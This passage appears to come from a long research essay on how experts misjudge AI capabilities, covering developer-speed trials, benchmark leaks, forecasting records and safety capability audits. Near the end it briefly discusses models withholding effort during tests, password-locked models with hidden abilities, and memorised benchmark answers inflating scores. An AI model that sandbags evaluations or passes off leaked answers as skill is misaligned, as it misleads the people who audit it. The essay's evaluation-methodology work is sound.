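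The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were so few participants. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, but even 2% longer is far from the 20% saving the programmers believed in. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, so they could estimate reasonably well in general but were wrong about the effect of AI.

In screen recordings of 74 tasks, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for replies, checking them and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

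The programmers and the outside experts overestimated how much the tools would help people who already knew their code very well. This is a narrower mistake than overestimating the model, and the result doesn't show that Claude was bad at programming. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for these same projects, although the agents tended to leave out documentation and tests. Better prompts or a better scaffold might also have produced a speed-up.

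METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who did withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to let a coin flip decide whether they could use AI.

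Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they depend on self-assessment, which had proved inaccurate in the first trial. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent believed AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

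Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output there. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Even so, the evidence from 2026 suggests a real benefit. Someone who cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about today's tools is probably underestimating them, because the trial tested models from early 2025.

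### GPT-4's rank on the bar exam

A score can also mislead because of the people it is compared with. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI did not explain how it had calculated the percentage.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, took the reported score of 298 out of 400 as given and examined how GPT-4 ranked against different groups of test-takers. The score is close to the 90th percentile on a chart for people who sat the Illinois exam in February. But most February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score much lower than the rest. The table shows the percentile for the same answers when compared with other groups.

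| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The last row follows from the one above it. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and about 62% score below GPT-4. Among those who passed, the share below GPT-4 is therefore

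(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.45.

Compared with people who qualified as lawyers, GPT-4 was slightly below average, and it was near the bottom on essays. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the simulated exam rejected Martínez's conclusion. The percentiles for first-time candidates are estimates because nobody publishes official ones, but the objection to using February candidates doesn't depend on them.

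Martínez also questioned the essay score. The graders were lawyers without training in marking this exam, they did not report using its official rubric, and at first they knew which essays GPT-4 had written. The claim that GPT-4 passed is still fairly safe. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 112 on the essays for a passing total of 270, and about 96% of first-time candidates score higher than 112 on the essays.

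The same study also found an underestimate. GPT-4 answered about 76% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with the original researchers' prompts, but 79.5% when Martínez added solved examples with explanations. That would lift it from the 79th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates on this half of the exam. So OpenAI's announcement overstated GPT-4's rank among candidates, even though it relied on a test that understated what the model could do.

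### Leaked answers on SWE-bench Verified

A model that has seen a test's answers during training can score well without being able to solve similar new problems. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems that OpenAI selected in 2024. The problems and their solutions come from public code, which AI companies use for training.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for leaks. It had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for 15 turns, trying different ways to get them to recall details. Each model reproduced the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from only a problem's identification code, and also gave the right line numbers.

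Leaked knowledge also helped in normal testing. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, which was correct. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. This is only a rough estimate of how much leaks raised the score, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the solutions and may have remembered answers to easier problems too.

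Other flaws made scores too low. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Most of the faulty problems had tests that rejected correct code, for example because a function didn't have a particular name. The faulty problems made up 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no leaked knowledge might not score much above 84%, however capable it was. The best published score was 80.9%, some of which came from memory, and bad tests accounted for much of the missing 19.1%.

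OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks. Small improvements on the old benchmark were no longer good evidence of progress, though this doesn't mean the models were poor programmers.

### Forecasts of progress

Forecasts are a different kind of judgment from claims about existing systems. They are easier to score because a forecaster usually gives a number and a date.

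In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public greatly underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months.

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath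 by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected, but it reached 94% by September.

Todd blames part of his error on uncertainty about the trend. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued. His scoring relies heavily on benchmarks, which are not independent. A model that reasons unexpectedly well will beat the forecasts in both mathematics and programming, so several misses may come from one mistake. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found the same pattern in an earlier set of forecasts, with superforecasters again the furthest behind.

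People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025, and Epoch AI later reviewed the results. The table shows the scores on four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score shown to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
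| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was because OpenAI announced o3's score of 24% while the survey was open. That score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was too high, though if OpenAI's audit is right, models probably couldn't have reached that score without leaked answers. Forecasters expected three AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Most forecasters had found the survey through a newsletter or posts on X, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they underestimated revenue despite being unusually optimistic about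 progress.

Some forecasts overestimated the speed of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change they expected to take ten months takes about fifteen. They revised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. The result depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging over categories gave 58 to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A further review by their organisation, the AI Futures Project, gave a range of 70 to 90%.

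Both of these forecasts were partly wrong about systems that already existed. Binksmith and colleagues told their respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, which from the correct starting point would have given 72% and halved the error. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, and this was the main reason that part of their scenario fell behind.

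### Why famous cases can't settle the direction

Todd found that almost everyone had expected too little, but a different set of forecasts gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of what it calls the loudest public predictions. By August 2026 five had come due, and four of those had failed. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions are often extreme, so this sample was likely to include many that expected progress too soon.

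Claims about existing systems have the same problem, and it is harder to see. An underestimate becomes visible only when somebody later gets the system to do the task. If nobody tries again, the mistaken claim goes uncorrected. People who try and fail probably won't write about it, because few readers want to hear that GPT-3 still can't do something. Writers repeat the successes for years, but nobody counts the claims of inability that were correct.

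Suppose experts have made 1,000 claims that existing AI systems can't do something, and 100 of those claims are false. People publicise 30 of the false claims and only 9 of the 900 true ones. Someone who collects the published cases finds that 30 of 39 claims were false and concludes that experts are wrong 77% of the time, although the true figure is 10%.

In general, if r is the true share of false claims, a the chance that a false claim becomes a published reversal and b the chance that a true claim becomes a published confirmation, then

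published reversal rate = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b).

With the values above, a is 30% and b is 1%. The table shows what a collector would find if experts were wrong less or more often.

| True share of false claims | Share of false claims among published cases |
|---|---|
| 2% | 38% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 40% | 95% |

Collecting more stories of the same kind doesn't help, because the same publication bias affects them all. Recovering r requires knowing how much more likely reversals are to be published than confirmations, which nobody has measured.

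The claim that a model can do something is hard to refute, because a failed test is often weak evidence that it can't. Overestimates may therefore be discovered less often than underestimates. The errors about programmers' speed and the bar exam came to light because the claims were narrow enough to check. If experts made 100 errors in each direction, and 30 of the underestimates but only 10 of the overestimates became known, the published record would suggest that experts are three times as likely to underestimate AI as to overestimate it. The bias could run the other way in fields where a failed product attracts more attention than an overlooked ability.

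### A study that could settle it

A fair count has to start with all kinds of claims, not just those later proved wrong. Researchers could randomly sample dated statements about named models from papers, official documents and the press, with equal numbers saying that a model could and couldn't do something. Much of the sample could come from the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor collected for *Frontier Lag*. For each claim, readers who don't know what happened later would write down the exact task, any restriction such as "without tools", and the score that would prove the claim wrong.

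The researchers would then retest the same models, which is possible if the weights are public or the company still offers the original version. Each model would get the same elicitation budget for prompts, scaffolds and repeated attempts. The researchers would develop the prompts and scaffolds on practice questions, then take the final score from new questions that could not have leaked. They would test claims that a model could do something in the same way, and count a claim as an overestimate only if the model still failed.

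For each claim that a system couldn't do something, it would help to report whether methods known at the time disprove it and whether later methods do. The expert could have found the error if methods known at the time were enough, but a false claim that only later methods disprove may have been reasonable.

Even a good procedure will miss some abilities. The researchers could estimate what share it misses by including password-locked models, whose hidden abilities are known. If the procedure recovers 80% of those abilities and overturns 20 of 100 inability claims, the number of false claims is probably nearer 25. This correction would be approximate, because deliberately hidden abilities may be easier or harder to bring out than ones nobody has noticed.

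The sample would have to be large. Suppose 15% of inability claims and 10% of ability claims turn out to be wrong. With 200 claims of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 6.5 points, so the study couldn't show which error was more common. With 1,000 of each kind, the margin falls to about 3 points, which would be enough.

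## Why the same mistakes recur

Nobody has made a fair count of experts' errors, but the known cases are detailed enough to show what went wrong in each. Some tests gave the model little chance to succeed. In other cases, people judged AI by an outdated model or an inaccurate report. Others had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

The table lists the main problems with tests (the first four rows) and with information (the last three).

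| Cause | Clearest case | What would confirm it | How it could cause an overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor prompt | GPT-3 and nonsense questions | The same model succeeds on new questions with another prompt | Testers try many prompts and report the best score |
| No tools | GPT-4 Turbo attacking flawed programs | The same model succeeds when it can run code | The tools do the part of the task in dispute |
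| Too few attempts or tokens | AISI's hacking tasks | The success rate rises with the budget | Testers count one right answer among many, which a user couldn't pick out |
| Faulty scoring | SWE-bench tests that rejected correct code | Experts accept answers that the software marked wrong | The model saw the answers in training |
| Old model | Medical papers on outdated models | A newer model succeeds in the same set-up | An update makes the model worse |
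| Weaker version | Questions that Marcus and Davis screened in AI Dungeon | The full version available at the time succeeds | Readers use a weaker version than the testers did |
| Second-hand report | Summaries of the Oxford health-advice study | The original report makes a narrower claim | Headlines leave out the conditions behind a success |

Researchers have to remove these problems before they can identify an error of judgment. They could give someone the full results of a good test of a current model, then ask them to predict how it will do on more questions in the same set-up. If the predictions are wrong in a consistent way, the person's reasoning is at fault.

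### Judging a model like a person

People are good at judging one another from very little evidence. In *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy*, Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues (2026) told 224 people whether an imaginary test-taker had solved one arithmetic problem within 30 seconds, then asked whether that person would solve 14 others. Their average predictions closely matched how real people who had solved or failed the first problem did on the others. Even the participants who were worst at arithmetic predicted well.

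This works because people mostly find the same problems hard, so failing an easy problem is much stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Suppose half of a group is good at arithmetic and half is poor at it. The good half get an easy sum wrong 2% of the time, and the poor half 20%. If someone from the group gets it wrong, the chance that they are good at arithmetic falls from 50% to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20), or about 9%. On a hard sum, which the good half get wrong 50% of the time and the poor half 95%, a wrong answer lowers the chance only to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.95), or about 34%.

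Different things may be hard for a language model than for a person. If a good model got 10% of easy sums wrong because of how it reads digits, and a poor one still got 20% wrong, a mistake would leave a 33% chance that the model was good. Someone who judged the model as they would a person would put that chance at 9%.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. In their study, ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, while people recruited online averaged 67%. The problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others.

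Researchers paid 911 people for accurate predictions of whether ChatGPT would solve particular problems. On average, these people expected it to succeed 80% of the time, which was almost exactly right. But they expected about 90% on the problems people find easiest and 65% on the hardest, and their predictions explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results. Another 222 people predicted how a random person would do, and their predictions explained 39% of the variation in human results.

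Dreyfuss and Raux also showed people one success or failure and asked them to revise their estimate for a different problem. A failure lowered estimates more when the failed problem was one people find easy. A critic reasons the same way when deciding that a model can't do hard sums because it got an easy one wrong. The effect was modest. By the paper's estimates, failing an easy problem lowered people's estimates for ChatGPT by roughly 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one, while solving a hard problem raised them by roughly 13 points more than solving an easy one. So in this experiment, this reasoning led people to overrate the model after an impressive success more than it led them to dismiss it after a silly mistake.

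In another of their experiments, 117 people chose 60 times whether to give a problem to ChatGPT or to a person. People did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%) and ChatGPT did better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to a person and the hard ones to ChatGPT. When the software had a name and seemed to type its replies, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box".

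The same habit can also put people off a good system. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes made by Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot that is usually accurate. All the answers were useless, but some were stranger than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. These parents were wrong about Dewey, but an experiment on one chatbot can't show whether chatbots that make strange mistakes are less accurate overall. That would require comparing many chatbots.

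*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered a wider range of subjects, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Each respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Most respondents kept their original estimates when the questions were paired at random, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs likely to prompt a revision. They collected 18,972 responses in all.

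The small model learned to predict people's reactions fairly well. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, it correctly identified the pair that had about 81% of the time. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. Vafa and colleagues warn that this pattern doesn't hold for every pair.

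Reacting more often to failures than to successes isn't necessarily a bias, because someone who already expects a right answer learns little from seeing one. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, 43% of the estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, so seeing a right answer could not raise them.

The main harm that Vafa and colleagues found was overconfidence. People who saw Llama-2 70B answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do a basic sum, which it got wrong. The researchers also used the small model's predictions, instead of real people's, to estimate how well eight language models matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored best for users who only need a model to be more likely right than wrong, and worst for users who require 99% confidence. But at the 99% level the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so that ranking is weak evidence.

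How hard people find a question still gives some indication of whether a model can answer it. Dreyfuss and Raux found no correlation, but they tested one older model on one set of problems. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that models do better on questions people find easy, although they made errors at every level of difficulty. In *SciPredict* (2026), which asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments, people's difficulty ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. A model's failure on an easy question is therefore some evidence of low ability, but much weaker evidence than it would be for a person.

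These experiments mostly tested members of the public, so they don't show how far experts share the habit. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a study by Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance. Experts who have used many models might predict better, or they might just be more confident without being more accurate.

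Fluent writing also misleads people, but mostly towards overestimates. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators were worse at noticing a chatbot's errors when its answers were more plausible and fluent. People who write clearly and confidently about a technical subject often know it. Similarly, according to Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that a person who can do one sophisticated task can probably do many others, but that a machine's success at one task doesn't justify the same conclusion.

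People who project will be too pessimistic about tasks that humans find hard and too optimistic about tasks that humans find easy, even after seeing good test results. A poor prompt would not produce this pattern, because it affects the model's score, not how people interpret that score.

### Performance and competence

Firestone thinks researchers should look for hidden obstacles when a machine fails, as psychologists do with infants and chimpanzees. He illustrates this with programs that recognise images.

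Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image-recognition program mistake a cat for a dog. Some researchers took this as proof that machines process images very differently from people. But the program receives every detail of the digital file, while a person sees the picture on a screen and through imperfect eyes. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool programs after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. Those changes made the cat look more like a dog to people too, at least when they saw the picture briefly.

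In another example, a program labels a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle". It can only choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can say that the picture shows grey bars. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, the people agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

Firestone also describes a failure that he thinks reflects a missing ability. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one problem, people needed six examples, but the best network was no better than chance after a million. The task was simple, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and even ducklings can do a similar task, so Firestone found no obvious obstacle that could explain the failure.

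Kim and colleagues' networks passed signals in one direction only, and some researchers inferred that such tasks require feedback connections. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, concluded that feedback might not be necessary. Firestone knew of an earlier version of their work and called their solution inefficient. So he had good grounds for saying that these networks couldn't learn the task efficiently, but it would have been too strong to say that no network of this type could learn it at all.

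One objection to the distinction is that it can excuse any failure, because a model's defenders can always say that it had the competence but the conditions were wrong. The distinction is useful only if they name the obstacle and predict that the model will succeed without it. Defenders of GPT-3 did this when they said it would reject nonsense if the prompt allowed it to. The excuse becomes less believable each time testers remove a proposed obstacle and the model still fails.

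A second objection is that competence may not matter to users. This is a good reason to also report performance in ordinary use, but it doesn't justify saying that the model can't do better.

### Holding machines to a human standard

Millière and Rathkopf argue that when a language model succeeds at a task, researchers ask whether it really has the ability, but when it fails, they rarely ask whether something kept it from showing an ability it has.

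The clearest example concerns grammar. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

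Researchers can also exaggerate how well people do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* defines as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why researchers should ignore people's slips when judging their grammar but count every slip a model makes.

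*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* retested an earlier claim that people understand short, tricky texts much better than models do. People did well only when they could look back at the text after reading the question. When the researchers made that harder, people's accuracy fell below that of several models. But a model can use the whole text while it answers, so the new condition may have been unfair to people. The experiment shows that the human score depended heavily on the test conditions, but not that the models understood more.

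Fixing unequal conditions is sometimes hard because people may disagree about what a test is meant to measure. Webb and colleagues found that language models could solve analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test with a scrambled alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without tools. A critic would say that keeping track of positions is part of solving the analogy.

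Millière and Rathkopf propose to settle such disputes by looking inside the model. If a failure comes from parts that play no role when the model succeeds, it isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability. Researchers have done this with small networks that learn a simple kind of addition. Some had already learned a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it and lowered their scores. This evidence is much harder to get for a large commercial model, so most disputes will continue to depend on how the model behaves.

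Millière and Rathkopf also criticise the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it succeeds by a different method from people. They call this assumption mechanistic chauvinism. A network that has only memorised a table of sums can't add, but one with its own general method for addition can, even if no child learns to add that way. This bias can lead critics to keep claiming that a model lacks an ability after it has succeeded, because they can say that it isn't "really" adding, for example.

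Human thought is arguably the only clear example of thinking with language, but Millière and Rathkopf accept it only as a starting point, not as a required standard. If the definition of an ability includes having a human brain, machines lack that ability by definition, and no experiment can test whether they have it.

Their paper gives good examples of unfair tests but no count, so it doesn't show that researchers usually lean this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the bias as the opposite of anthropomorphism, the error of reading human traits into a model too readily. Millière and Rathkopf "suspect" that researchers dismiss abilities because they want to avoid anthropomorphism, which is plausible but untested. To look for the bias directly, researchers could ask graders to mark a mixture of human and machine answers, and tell only half the graders which are which. Lower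 marks from the informed graders for the same machine answers would show a bias against AI, while higher marks would show that they were overrating it.

### Arguments about what language models can do in principle

Some people think language models can't do a task because of how the models work. This reasoning supports that conclusion only if it applies to the models as people use them and to tasks of the size in question.

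Merrill and Sabharwal's theoretical work meets the first condition for some claims. As Millière and Rathkopf summarise it, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can't solve many problems that need a sequence of steps if it has to answer in a single pass. This supports the claim that no prompt would let such a model answer these problems immediately at every length. It doesn't support the claim that the model can't solve them at all, since it can write out the steps. It also doesn't show whether a particular model can do a five-step sum at once, because the general limit doesn't specify how long a problem must be before that model fails.

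The argument that language models are "just autocomplete" is weaker. Lin points out that "autocomplete" describes how developers first train a model, while users interact with a system that has been trained further and may have tools. Critics who make this argument also confuse the form of the output with what it can contain. A calculator that prints one digit at a time can still give the right answer. To show that predicting the next word prevents a model from doing arithmetic, a critic would have to explain why the model can't predict the right digits.

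Lin adds that many such slogans began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots", for instance, was shorthand for a critique of large models that also covered their training data and social harms. People later used it as a complete account of what the models could do.

Lin finds the same kind of reasoning in official policies. In April 2026 the policies of the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science described generative AI as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that the description doesn't specify a task. If it means that AI can't do creative work of a human standard, it became untenable when AI solved open mathematical problems later that year. If it means that only a human can think like a human, no result could refute it, and it doesn't help an editor judge a manuscript.

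A theory does the most harm when people take it to mean that testing is pointless. A critic who believes that a model only matches patterns will see one failure as confirmation and find little reason to try a second prompt. To check whether the theory is behind the mistake, a colleague could ask the critic before the test which result would change their mind. A critic misled by a poor test should accept a success that others can repeat, but one who relies on the theory may explain it away. Critics with strong theoretical views can still change their minds in response to evidence, as Hofstadter eventually did.

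Theories can cause overestimates in the same way. Lin's examples of slogans include "superhuman reasoners" and "proto-agents". Someone who accepts such a description may not check whether a model can do an ordinary task.

### Incentives

Sceptics, AI companies and evaluators may all gain from particular conclusions, but there is much less evidence about how this affects their judgment. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting, is unusually open about its stake. Its critique, *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, begins by disclosing that much of the company's work would be obsolete if simple software around a language model could beat human forecasters. That stake does not show that the criticism was wrong.

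AI companies have reasons to overestimate or underestimate what their models can do. A high score helps to sell a model, while a finding that it is too weak to be dangerous makes it easier to release. OpenAI used a flattering comparison in its announcement about the bar exam, and Meta rated its own models as low-risk after a limited test of hacking, both of which fit the companies' interests. But OpenAI also stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, where its models scored well, and Google researchers showed that a rival's model could do more than Meta had reported. These cases are too few to show how much incentives matter.

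The high costs and usage caps that evaluators face are better documented than their motives. Testers who warn about dangerous AI may gain attention by finding dangers, and testers who depend on a company for access may prefer to reassure it. Evidence for either motive would have to show that evaluators with different interests reach different conclusions from the same results.

Most of the errors described here can be explained without incentives. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants had no stake in AI and earned more for accurate predictions, but they still assumed that tasks harder for people would be harder for ChatGPT. The bonuses were at most 30 cents per prediction, but Dreyfuss and Raux cite work in which much larger bonuses made little difference to this kind of error. Researchers could test whether incentives affect what a particular expert says by comparing the expert's public statements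 with private bets. If an expert says that a model can't do something but bets that it can, the statement doesn't come from misjudging the model.

### Why users often find abilities first

Hobbyists discovered step-by-step prompting before researchers published it, partly because there were so many hobbyists. Suppose one person in 500 would think of a certain trick while trying to get a model to do arithmetic. If people's ideas are independent, the chance that at least one person on a team of 20 testers will think of it is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4%. Among 5,000 users, the chance is above 99.9%.

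The variety of people trying a model matters as much as their number, because different prompts and settings bring out different abilities. Twenty researchers with similar training may all try similar prompts, whereas users bring different problems and habits. Users also want the task done, so they have a reason to keep trying after a failure, while a tester running a fixed benchmark records the failure and moves on.

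Users then publish what worked. This spreads useful discoveries quickly, but it can also make luck look like ability. If a model gets a puzzle right by chance 1% of the time and 1,000 people try it, about ten will succeed. Someone who sees only their posts may overestimate the model as badly as a critic who tried one poor prompt underestimates it. Running the published prompt on a few dozen new puzzles would show whether the users had found an ability, because lucky guesses would rarely be repeated.

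Nobody seems to have measured how often users find abilities before developers do. Companies may discover many abilities that they never publish, and the best-known cases are the ones where outsiders found the ability first.

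## What the record implies for safety audits

A capability audit assesses whether a model has abilities that would make its release or use dangerous. Auditors who conclude that it has none are claiming that the model can't do something, as GPT-3's critics did. Few people came to harm from believing that GPT-3 couldn't recognise nonsense, but a company that wrongly believes its model can't help an attacker may release it to millions of people.

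Auditors also work under worse conditions than most critics, often with only a few weeks before release, while users will have months or years to find better methods. In the comments on the LessWrong post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, one reader pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people will later fine-tune it and build scaffolds for it. Another replied that companies sometimes have specialised in-house versions, which might do better, and don't seem to test those either.

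### Three premises

The argument that a model is safe because of what it can't do has three premises:

1. The model failed, meaning that it scored below the level the auditors consider dangerous.
2. The auditors' elicitation was strong enough that nobody could do much better with the model today.
3. Later improvements will stay within a safety margin.

If all three premises are true and the test measures the right ability, the model will stay below the danger line. But if the auditors are 90% sure of each premise, and the premises are independent, they can be only 0.9³, or about 73%, sure of all three. A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is flawed, so the remaining 27% isn't the chance that the model is dangerous.

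The first premise may be wrong, because a recorded failure can be the scorer's mistake, as when SWE-bench's tests rejected correct code. METR therefore wants someone to read every run that fell short of full marks and write down why. If a model often fails easy tasks, the set-up may be at fault. If it scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on six runs of the same ten-point task, the software may be crashing or the instructions may be ambiguous. When auditors throw out or repeat faulty runs, the total score shouldn't go down, and METR treats a significant drop as evidence that they are gaming the test.

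A model can also get a reassuringly low score by chance. If it solves 5 of 100 tasks, its success rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. In an example protocol for testing AI agents, METR (2024) proposes that if the interval includes the danger threshold, auditors rerun all the tasks until the whole interval is below the threshold or they decide to treat the model as above it. They also have to correct for stopping as soon as the result suits them. The rule sensibly counts an unclear result against the model, but repeating the tasks reduces only random variation, so it can't correct a low score caused by a bad prompt.

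### Whether the elicitation was strong enough

The second premise failed in most cases from GPT-3 onwards. Of these cases, Meta's hacking test is the closest to an audit, and Naptime's tools overturned its results within two months.

METR's guidelines are meant to prevent this by separating practice tasks from test tasks. The auditors first give the model good tools and at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and acting as an agent. They run it on the practice tasks, find the main causes of failure and try to remove them. They can stop once they have addressed every major type of failure, or the top five if new types keep appearing. Then they run the model on the test tasks, where they may still fix bugs and other spurious failures, but not real ones.

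Some failures are harder to classify because fixing them on one task makes the agent worse at another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but one that never checks will make careless mistakes. METR calls these cases "tradeoffs" and lets auditors either correct them during the test or look for a general fix on the practice tasks. METR acknowledges that the score can still be too low if auditors mistake a fixable failure for a real one, or too high if they make the opposite mistake.

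At the end, the auditors declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team would find one by trying 100 different strategies. This limit is reasonable, but it means that auditors can still miss large improvements. OpenAI's researchers could honestly have made this declaration about GPT-3's arithmetic in May 2020, two months before players of AI Dungeon discovered step-by-step prompting. METR's guidelines require tools and room for reasoning, so auditors following them would have caught Meta's mistake but not OpenAI's.

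The UK AI Security Institute has its own checklist, which covers experimental design as well as prompts and tools. Its researchers choose a baseline, run a pilot study and guard against leaked answers. They also share methods that failed, so that colleagues don't waste time on them. If an audit report lists failed methods, such as forty prompts that didn't work, outsiders can also judge how hard the auditors tried.

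### Fine-tuning as a test

Auditors with access to a model's weights can also train it briefly on the task. A model may withhold effort during a test, which is another reason not to rely on prompts alone.

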